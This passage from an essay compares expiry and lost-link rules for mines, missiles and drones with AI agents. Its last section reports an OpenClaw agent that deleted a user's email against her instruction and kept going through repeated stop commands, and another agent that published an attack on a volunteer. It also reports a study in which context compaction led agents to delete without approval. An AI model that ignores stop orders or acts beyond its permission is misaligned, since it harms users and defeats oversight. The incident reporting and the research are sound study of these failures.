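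Longer range can cancel that gain. In 2016, according to the think tank CSIS, the US Navy asked for $434 million to start modifying 245 Tomahawks to hit ships up to 1,000 nautical miles away. At 480 knots, a flight of that length takes a little over two hours. Even if the target's reported position is current at launch, a 20-knot ship could by then be anywhere within about 42 nautical miles of it. At the busy-water density, a circle that size would hold about 55 bystander ships. Commanders who trust a better seeker may also fire in crowded waters where McGrath would have held back.

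This may be why designers have added links as well as better sensors. The LRASM has a datalink, and Scharre notes that operators can redirect a later land-attack Tomahawk to a different target in flight through a two-way satellite link. A link can also carry information that no seeker could collect. A seeker may correctly identify an enemy frigate, but it can't detect that the frigate's crew surrendered twenty minutes ago or that a ceasefire has begun.

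## Mines and torpedoes: laws that make a weapon expire

A mine can't detect a ceasefire either, and may stay armed for decades after one. Once the soldiers who laid it have left, nobody can correct it or call it back. Governments have tried to deal with this by requiring some weapons to deactivate automatically. Such a rule sets an expiry limit, a bound on time, energy, money or permission after which a system can no longer act.

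### The rules of 1907

A contact mine explodes when a ship's hull touches it. If it isn't anchored, a two-knot current will carry it two nautical miles in an hour and 48 in a day, which may take it far from any battle.

Article 1 of the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 (published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian) requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must do so when it misses its target.

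The rule for drifting mines combines an expiry limit with a lost-link rule, because the hour starts when control ends, not when the mine enters the water. A crew that still controls its mines may keep them live longer, presumably because it can warn off neutral ships. Anchored mines have no time limit in this article unless they start to move. They stay where the crew put them, so a navy can chart them and clear them later.

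The torpedo is the closest of these weapons to a missile. After a miss, it keeps going until its fuel or battery runs out. It may then float with a live warhead, as dangerous to a passing ship as a drifting mine. The convention therefore requires a torpedo that has missed to become harmless, not just to stop running.

Hague Convention VIII has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, though it has influenced the customary law on sea mines. It also covers only contact mines, and many later mines react to a ship's magnetic field or sound instead. Fletcher (2026) reported in *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* that US forces were still struggling to clear magnetic mines from the Strait of Hormuz in late November 2026.

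### The 1996 protocol

The rules for land mines are more exact. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It took effect on 3 December 1998, and the United Nations lists 107 parties to it. It does not apply to anti-ship mines.

Its strictest time limits are for anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or by artillery, rocket or missile. These mines must have two features:

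- **Self-destruction:** a mechanism automatically destroys the mine. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- **Self-deactivation:** the mine stops working because a part it needs has run out for good. The treaty gives a battery as its example. With both features combined, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

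This makes the battery a safety device in law. It works well as a backup because it only has to run down, whereas a self-destruct mechanism has to set off an explosion on time.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless the army marks and fences the area, has soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out, and, before leaving, either clears the mines or hands the area to another state's forces that accept these duties. The law thus accepts supervision as a substitute for expiry. But if an enemy attack drives the army out, the treaty excuses it from these duties for as long as it can't carry them out. This can leave permanent mines with nobody watching them, whereas under the 1907 rule a drifting mine's time limit began when control of it was lost.

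The treaty's rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines are much looser. These mines need a self-destruct or similar mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the treaty sets no number of days or failure rate for them.

Governments could also postpone the standard for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect, until December 2007. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. During the postponement, its scattered mines needed only one of the two features.

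### How many mines may stay live

Let *f* be the share of activated mines that fail to self-destruct, and *b* the share of those failures that the backup also misses. The treaty requires:

f × b ≤ 0.001

If *f* is 10%, the most the treaty allows, then *b* can be at most 1%. The backup must disable at least 99% of the mines that should have destroyed themselves and didn't. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120. A better self-destruct mechanism leaves the backup with less to do:

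| Share failing to self-destruct | Mines left, out of 10,000 | Share of these the backup must disable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 5% | 500 | 98% |
| 2% | 200 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 90% |

The backup has to achieve this in mines that have already failed to self-destruct, which may be harder than in new ones. A hard landing, for example, might damage both features. But a mine that fails to self-destruct because its battery died early is probably already unable to detect anyone.

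### What deminers found in Kuwait

US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before governments agreed the protocol. The mines had timers set for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and batteries meant to run out within 120 days. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined the mines' performance in *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002).

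The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99%. At that rate, about 12 of the 118,000 mines should have failed. But the contractor CMS, which cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977 unexploded American mines in that sector alone.

The Pentagon disputed the data from the contractor, CMS, and one entry does look wrong. CMS counted 746 unexploded anti-tank mines of a type fired by artillery, although the military had reported firing only 432. Excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the expected number. The Department of Defense (2004) also objected that the GAO had made landmines look less reliable by confusing them with other unexploded munitions. But CMS listed mines separately, so this can't explain its total of 1,977. The Pentagon offered no count of its own, and its project manager for mines, who had visited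 the clearance work, thought CMS's records were accurate.

Yet 1,977 is only about 1.7% of the mines used, well within the 10% that the treaty would later allow. The true share was probably higher, since the count leaves out the other six sectors and Iraq. The US Army's 1998 field manual gives a failure rate of 2% to 5%, which the treaty would also allow. A mine can therefore be legal even if it falls far short of the Pentagon's claims.

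The Pentagon based its claims on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines, none of which remained live afterwards. Even if no mine fails in 67,000 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45 in a million, at the usual 95% confidence. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Pentagon officials cited a 6 in a million chance that an anti-personnel mine would stay active past its set time. Showing that by testing alone would take about 500,000 mines with no failures. Army manuals also warn that these mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces.

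Many failures are harmless. In one later test, 66 of 564 mines from the Volcano system failed, but only one of them could still explode. Another 24 had never armed. The treaty's percentages apply only to activated mines, so they leave out those that never arm.

The contractor's staff also said they had seen what they took to be unexploded American mines go off in Kuwait, with no apparent trigger, more than a year after the war. The batteries should have been dead for many months, and the staff suspected the desert heat. A flat battery stops a mine from detecting a footstep but leaves the explosive in place. A mine that explodes in the heat no longer "functions as a mine", so it doesn't count toward the treaty's limit of one in a thousand.

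Deminers can't tell by looking whether a mine has deactivated, so they have to treat each one as dangerous. Human Rights Watch (2024) therefore considers clearing self-deactivating mines just as dangerous, slow and expensive as clearing permanent ones.

### Harm before the limit

Human Rights Watch's more basic objection is that, until it expires, an expiring mine is no better than a permanent one at distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

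By a rough calculation, most of the danger comes early. If 10,000 mines only just meet the treaty's limits and none explodes before day 30, they produce 300,000 mine-days by then, where a mine-day is one live mine for one day. The 1,000 that fail to self-destruct could add up to 90,000 more by day 120. The ten that remain live after that produce 3,650 a year, so they would take more than a century to match the total from the first four months.

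The same calculation supports the expiry limit. Ten thousand permanent mines would produce 3.65 million mine-days in their first year, about nine times as many. The mines may also be more dangerous to civilians in later days, because people go back to their fields when the fighting stops.

When a mine's timer is short, its battery life matters more than the timer setting. Ten thousand mines set for four hours add up to fewer than 1,700 live mine-days if every timer works. If 2% of the timers fail, and those 200 mines stay live until their batteries die on day 120, they alone account for 24,000.

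American troops faced their own side's live mines in 1991. The Air Force flew more than 35 missions with Gator, a system that scatters anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines from aircraft, without reporting where the mines had fallen. Army units then found themselves moving through these minefields. Human Rights Watch quotes a warning to troops that their rapid advance could bring them into "activated Gator minefields". The mines had timers, but these were little use to soldiers who didn't know where the mines were or when they would expire. US records attribute no American casualties to American mines, although the military could not identify the exact weapon behind 142 casualties.

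The timer can also be dangerous. American mines may self-destruct once 80% of the set time has passed, so a 15-day mine may explode at any point from day 12, even if people are nearby.

In March 2026, images from villages near the Iranian city of Shiraz showed what weapons experts identified as Gator anti-vehicle mines. The United States is the only party to the war known to have them, but its Central Command declined to comment, CBS News reported. Witnesses told a visitor accompanied by Iranian officials that a 31-year-old father had died there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If a mine killed him before its timer ran out, even a perfect self-destruct mechanism would not have saved him. Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether US forces had laid the mines and whether they had warned civilians. The 1996 protocol requires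 such a warning for scattered mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

Governments have drawn opposite conclusions from this objection. In negotiations for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, the United States sought an exemption for anti-personnel mines that expire. The other governments refused. The treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that expire, and the United States never joined. In December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy with "no geographic limits" on landmines. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that commanders may now decide where and when to use mines that expire. An expiry limit makes each mine less dangerous over its lifetime, but it can also lead a government to use mines in more places.

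### Why a missile expires without a law

Neither the 1907 article nor the 1996 protocol limits how long a missile's battery may last, and the protocol mentions missiles only as a way to deliver mines. A missile's battery lasts only minutes because the flight is short and a bigger battery would add weight for no military gain. A mine works by waiting, so its user may want it to last for months or years, but the people who later walk over the ground have no say in its design. An AI agent is more like the mine in this respect, since it stops only if someone gives it a budget or credentials that run out.

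Armies have some reason of their own to want mines that expire, because their soldiers may need to cross the mined ground. According to the GAO, American self-destructing mines had used the same basic design since 1970, 25 years before the protocol. In reports after the Gulf War, the military asked for a more flexible scattered mine that commanders could switch off to let their own troops through and then switch on again.

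Batteries also age in storage, and the US government once planned to let its whole stock of anti-personnel mines expire this way. In 2014 it held about three million mines, whose batteries had a shelf life of 36 years, and it decided not to replace them or extend their life. Human Rights Watch expected the mines to become unusable by the early 2030s. This kind of limit lasts only until someone fits new batteries, as Iran did with its Phoenix missiles.

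## Lost links: the United States directive on weapon autonomy and jammed drones

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, first set out the Pentagon's rules for when a weapon that acts without its operator must stop. It also included a rule for armed drones that lose their link to the operator. Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), leaves that rule out. Meanwhile, both sides in Ukraine have turned to drones that keep operating on their own when jamming cuts the link.

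The directive binds the American armed forces, but it is a policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review it requires for some weapons "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not cover mines or cyberspace weapons, so it would not apply to an AI agent built to break into an enemy's computers, even if no one supervised the agent.

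### Why a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who chooses the target, so a missile that steers itself for the whole flight can still be semi-autonomous.

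Missiles that find their target after launch are hard to classify because the seeker may lock onto anything inside its acquisition basket. Both versions of the directive class them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the basket are ones an operator selected. The crew has to identify the aircraft or ship, since the missile doesn't have to recognise it, and also has to pick the moment to fire and send mid-course updates if the missile can receive them.

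With some exceptions, the directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. A semi-autonomous weapon needs testing and a legal review but not this senior approval. In 2019, seven years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson told the defence news site Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it, or officials had granted waivers.

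There is a good case for the classification. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM has decided to attack a particular aircraft, and a commander or a court can hold the pilot responsible for that decision. Armed forces have used such missiles for decades and know roughly how they go wrong. If every homing missile needed approval from three senior officials, they would spend much of their time on familiar weapons and have less for new ones.

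But the classification depends on people's intentions and behavior, which can change while the weapon stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly find and track targets and carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator must decide whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. A change of instructions could turn it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

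The word "maximize" also sets no minimum. A crew relying on an hour-old report in busy water might do everything possible to improve the odds and still leave an undiscriminating seeker with a one-in-fourteen chance of picking the right ship. That crew would arguably have met the definition. Other provisions of the directive, above all the duty to follow the law of war, should stop such a shot, but the label "semi-autonomous" does not mean that the shot is safe for bystanders.

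The 2023 version did tighten one part of the definition. The first version let operators select "specific target groups" but didn't define the term. The second gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class or type of target, such as a model of tank. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model would therefore be autonomous even though a person chose the model. The exclusion also seems to rule out a class as broad as "any armored vehicle", though Just Security suggests that the Pentagon still leaves it unclear whether such a class would qualify.

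In a harder case, also from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 km/h could travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. A drone would have to decide whether each tank it found there belonged to the original formation. The operator selected a formation that has since broken up, so the drones would be making much of the selection themselves.

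Even a target that a person has clearly selected can be the wrong one. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, reports that early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A weapon aimed at that building would have been semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, and even a perfect seeker would have hit the school. The strike also drew attention to the AI systems that help US forces identify targets, though the article does not establish that one of them caused the mistake.

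CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would bring software that recommends targets under the same rules as the missile. It would also make the category very large, since most modern attacks depend on software at some step. The advantage is that scrutiny would come before anyone fires, when the school's label could have been corrected.

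### A duty to stop or ask

Both versions require weapons to complete an engagement within the time the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2023 version also requires weapons to stay within the intended geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

Unlike the 1996 mines protocol, the directive gives no number for its expiry limit. It leaves the figure to the people who plan each weapon and each attack. This flexibility is useful because no single limit would suit both an empty ocean and a shipping lane, but it also allows a long search if the commander intends one.

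The limit on area helps because a fast weapon can travel far within a time limit. With only a 30-minute limit, an armed drone flying at 100 km/h could attack something 50 km from where it started. If the operator also confines it to a radius of 5 km, the area it can reach is a hundred times smaller, and if people are spread evenly, it may come across a hundred times fewer bystanders.

An air-to-air missile meets the time limit almost automatically, because its battery runs out within minutes. Designers have to build the limit into a drone that can circle for hours or an uncrewed boat that can stay at sea for weeks.

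Asking the operator requires a working link, so a weapon that passes its time or area limit while jammed must end the engagement. The duty therefore works as a lost-link rule only for weapons that have passed those limits, and does not require a jammed weapon still within them to behave any differently.

The 2023 version also requires less certainty. Testing and training need only provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, whereas in 2012 they were supposed to "ensure" it. The newer standard is probably more realistic, given how far American mines in Kuwait fell short of their test results.

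### The lost-link rule of 2012

The 2012 rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons carried by or built into uncrewed platforms, such as a missile on a drone. Designers had to make sure that if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen.

Under the rule, a weapon that lost its link could still finish an attack on a target its operator had selected before the link failed. It did not have to turn back, land or destroy itself. The rule did not cover an AMRAAM or any other missile fired from a crewed fighter, so such a missile could keep searching for a target after losing its updates.

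The rule made designers consider in advance what a weapon would do if it lost its link, the condition an enemy was most likely to create. It seems redundant at first, because a weapon meant to engage only selected targets shouldn't choose new ones with or without a link, but a drone might follow its operator's choices while the link worked and switch to its own when the link failed.

The directive's rule also allowed exceptions. A weapon that would pick new targets when jammed needed senior review, and its developers could ask the three senior officials to approve it.

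### What changed in 2023

The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version does not mention lost communications. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so its developers would need senior approval unless one of the exceptions applied. The two versions therefore treat a deliberate switch to autonomy in much the same way.

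The 2012 and 2023 versions differ more on jammed weapons that attack new targets unintentionally. The 2012 version specifically required designers to prevent this, whatever the cause. The 2023 version covers it only through general duties. It requires realistic testing against an enemy's countermeasures, and its glossary lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the possible causes of failure. A careful tester would probably examine what happens when the link drops, but the directive no longer explicitly requires it.

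| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | Must not attack targets the operator had not selected | No specific rule |
| Weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | Not mentioned separately | Needs senior review, with some exceptions |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A particular formation, not a type of target |
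| Supervised defensive weapons excused from senior review | Those defending crewed platforms and installations | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

The directive does not explain the omission. An official who briefed reporters in 2023 called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to a Department of Defense news story. Lawfare, a national security law website, also described the Pentagon's aim as clarity more than substantial change. But Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the new version seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. All three were describing the update as a whole, and none explained the missing sentence.

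The 2023 version dropped the rule about lost links, but another of its changes made links more important. Both versions exempt some defensive weapons, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react, from senior review if an operator supervises them and can step in. The 2012 version limited this exemption to weapons defending crewed platforms or installations, where the operator could often be close by. The 2023 version extended it to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and to networked weapons located away from the installation they protect.

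The gun on an uncrewed boat counts as supervised because a distant operator can stop it, which is possible only while the radio link works. The 2023 version of the directive requires such a weapon to be designed so that operators can intervene before it does unacceptable damage, but it doesn't specify what the gun should do when they can't. The old lost-link rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons. Extending it to supervised ones would have been one way to fill this gap.

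### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, and required annual reviews after that.

The memorandum contains no instruction on lost links, and its general aims conflict when a drone is jammed. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator can do neither for a drone whose link is dead. But the memorandum also aims to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. That passage seems aimed mainly at suppliers, because it mentions contract clauses as a means. Still, an enemy who can stop a drone by jamming it can disable such a system, which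 the passage is meant to prevent.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated revising the directive as one of two fashionable remedies for slow approvals and mentioned no new version. It is therefore also unclear what the next directive will require a jammed American weapon to do.

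Wood and Hamilton worry that testing an AI-enabled weapon can take longer than building the next version. Armed forces have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end. This would suit lost-link behaviour quite well. A fault may not show while the link is working, so testers would have to cut the link deliberately and repeat the test after each significant update.

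Some members of Congress feared that the rewrite would weaken the rules. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

Both versions of the directive require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and both set out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input. The judgement may come when a commander decides to launch the weapon and sets its limits, long before it finds a target. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This goes further than the directive, because a commander who launched a weapon and then lost the link to it would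 not be in the loop in the usual sense.

Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less worried. He had reason to think well of the existing text, but he also argued more generally that armed forces want reliable weapons and will insist on them. That is probably true of failures that waste a weapon or endanger its own side. Officers' reluctance to use the anti-ship Tomahawk gives his argument some support. It is less clear that the same self-interest protects bystanders near the target.

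Horowitz thought Congress could help by putting the central role of human decisions into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, which had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it, would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft does not define that phrase either. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Those reports could matter more than the requirement for human judgment, because they would show how often weapons attack something nobody selected.

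The directive's requirements also depend on whether the military follows up on them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) described a GAO survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored once deployed. The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. But a military that doesn't monitor a system while it is connected is unlikely to learn much about how it behaves after losing its link.

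### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon has attacked people without a link to its operator comes from a UN panel of experts' report on Libya's civil war, submitted to the Security Council in March 2021. In a short passage, the report said that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones in 2020 against the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and their supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, among the weapons used. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

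The panel reported that the Kargu-2 was used in Libya and described what the weapon was programmed to do. It did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or establish that anyone had died in one. Some news reports nevertheless described its use in Libya as the first time an autonomous drone had hunted down people.

The missing data connection does not prove that the drone was autonomous, since an AMRAAM also needs no connection at the end of its flight and counts as semi-autonomous. The important word in the panel's phrase is "find", because the distinction depends on whether the operator or the drone selected the target. If an operator marked a vehicle on a screen and the drone followed it after losing the link, the drone acted much like a fire-and-forget missile. If someone launched it towards a retreating column to attack whatever it recognised there,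 it was selecting targets itself. The passage does not make clear which happened.

The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone was autonomous. According to Just Security, STM says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes from start to finish. STM's account is evidence of how the drone is supposed to be used, but it can't establish what soldiers in Libya did, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Records of the drones' settings or of what operators saw before each attack might resolve the dispute.

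Disputes like this are harder to resolve because governments have no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But weapons that find their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and attacks them, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Harpy is unlikely to mistake civilians for its target because it looks for radar transmissions, but a drone that looks for trucks or people could make that mistake much more easily.

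### Jammed drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones routinely lose the link to their pilots. Many attack drones send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Both sides jam these signals, especially around the vehicles and positions they want to protect, so a drone is often most likely to lose the link as it approaches the target. The usual solution has been for the pilot to select a target on the screen, so that if the link then fails, the drone keeps following that target and strikes it by itself.

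Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, destroying one target takes an average of five to ten drones without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. These estimates come from the war rather than a controlled trial, and the gain must vary with the intensity of enemy jamming and the pilots' training.

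The same figures support an argument that autonomy can protect bystanders. A drone that misses its target often comes down with its explosives still on board. If *p* is the share of drones that hit, there are (1 − *p*)/*p* misses for every hit. A hit rate of 10–20% means four to nine misses for each target destroyed, while a rate of 70–80% means less than one miss for every two targets. At the higher rate, an army would scatter far fewer live warheads around the battlefield to destroy the same number of targets.

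However, an army whose drones work better may attack more targets. A hit rate also doesn't show what the other drones struck. A drone that loses its pilot and crashes in a field counts as a miss, and so does one that follows the wrong car. The number of wrong cars matters a great deal to people nearby, but it can't be determined from the published estimate.

The Pentagon's 2012 rule would have allowed most of this practice. If a pilot selected a tank and the enemy then jammed the signal, the drone could still hit that tank, because the rule forbade only the choice of a new target. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone, worked similarly. According to Just Security, they could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, although operators generally flew them until the final dive.

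Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, went somewhat further. Operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but Just Security reports that each drone could adjust its course after losing the radio signal and use its camera to identify targets and select which to attack first. This probably also fits the 2012 rule, if the drones stayed within the groups the operators had chosen. The setting also helped, because aircraft parked on a military airfield can't scatter as a tank formation can, and few civilian vehicles are likely to be among them.

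Russia's V2U is harder to reconcile with the rule. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous drone that Russia had deployed in February 2025. It reportedly works where radio control is impossible and uses AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. This description comes from Russia's enemy, and investigators may infer capabilities from a drone's equipment that its users don't rely on. If it is accurate, the V2U's designers apparently responded to jamming by letting the drone choose its own targets, which the 2012 rule was written to prevent when a weapon loses its link.

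In Ukraine, the enemy decides when to jam a drone's link. If every drone stopped whenever it lost contact, a jammer would be a complete defence, and the side that obeyed the stricter rule would lose most of its drones to jamming. The 2012 rule largely avoided this problem by letting a weapon finish an attack that a person had already chosen. Militaries are more tempted to go beyond that rule when jamming reaches far enough to cut the link before the pilot has found a target.

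The handover also differs from an air-to-air missile's, because a jammed drone takes over when its operator stops receiving information, whether or not the drone's own information is good enough. It does little to protect the operator, since a drone pilot, unlike a fighter pilot, is usually some distance from the target already and is in no more danger when the video link breaks. The handover helps the attack succeed, but people near the target lose the chance that the pilot will notice them and call it off.

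How serious that loss is depends mostly on when the link fails. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. In that time a civilian car could drive up beside the target, or the soldiers in a vehicle could climb out with their hands raised, but most of what the pilot last saw will still be true. If the link fails 20 minutes before the attack, a vehicle moving at a steady speed could be anywhere in an area more than a thousand times as large as the one it could reach in 36 seconds, and the pilot's choice of target would be a poor guide to what the drone finds there.

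## Two AI agents left running in February 2026

Jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, but an AI agent can lose an operator's instruction while its connection still works. This seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. Her agent began deleting her email and did not stop when she told it to. Earlier that month, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, apparently while its operator was paying little attention. Both agents used OpenClaw, free software that people run on their own computers.

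### The inbox

Yue had let her agent work on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The developer Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his blog, with a description of her screenshot of the chat. The agent sent her each command as it ran. One had the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. Another had a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

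At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later wrote to the agent, in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". Killing a process makes the computer's operating system end the program, so it works whatever the model does.

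It is still unclear why her messages had no effect. The agent's commands reached her phone, so the chat was working in at least one direction. OpenClaw may have held her messages in a queue until the end of the model's turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. In that case, the model would not have received "STOP OPENCLAW" until it had finished deleting. Or OpenClaw may have delivered the messages and the model carried on regardless. The agent apparently didn't answer even her first message, a simple question, which fits a queue slightly better. A queue would be much easier to fix, because a programmer can make the word "stop" interrupt the loop without changing the model.

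TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The smaller figure seems more likely, given the cut-off date and the keep list. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

Afterwards the agent replied "I violated it. You're right to be upset" and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The apology is weak evidence about the cause, because language models readily apologise when a user describes a mistake. The promise was also only text in the conversation, so the program could lose it in the same way as the original instruction.

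### How a summary loses an instruction

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction when a shorter version replaced the conversation. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Claude Code and Codex among the products that compact conversations by having a language model summarize them, so the risk is not limited to OpenClaw.

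The need for compaction would explain why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox. Suppose the program compacts the conversation at 100,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word) and each email takes up 500. An inbox of 50 emails uses a quarter of the space, and the model can see the original instruction throughout. In an inbox of several thousand, compaction begins after about 200 emails. Weeks of good behaviour on the small inbox were therefore almost no evidence of how the agent would behave on the large one.

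An instruction like Yue's is easy to leave out of a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a side constraint in *Lost in Context Compaction*, meaning a requirement about how to do a task that isn't itself the goal. Programs prompt the summarising model to preserve the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. The summary "The user is clearing out old email and the next batch is ready" could meet that standard while turning a request for suggestions into permission to delete.

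Wang and colleagues recreated the incident with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and a summarising prompt chosen to match it. In each of 100 sessions, they asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. After compaction they sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

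The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) in which the summary dropped the instruction, but in only 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept it. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, but it can't prove what happened on her computer, for which no full log is public.

Repeating the instruction may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues restated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary was unchanged, so the model may have had a new instruction not to act alongside a description of the job as deleting email. Correcting that description as well would probably work better.

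In wider tests, Wang and colleagues inserted side constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the compaction methods they evaluated kept an average of only 17% of them. In one set of tests, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the problem lies in rewriting the text rather than shortening it, because agents can solve as many software tasks when a program replaces old tool results with placeholders. But that comparison measured completed tasks, not obedience to side constraints. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a method that kept only the five most recent turns, without rewriting them, lost all the constraints placed at the start. Whether the program protects what the user typed seems to matter more than whether it rewrites the text.

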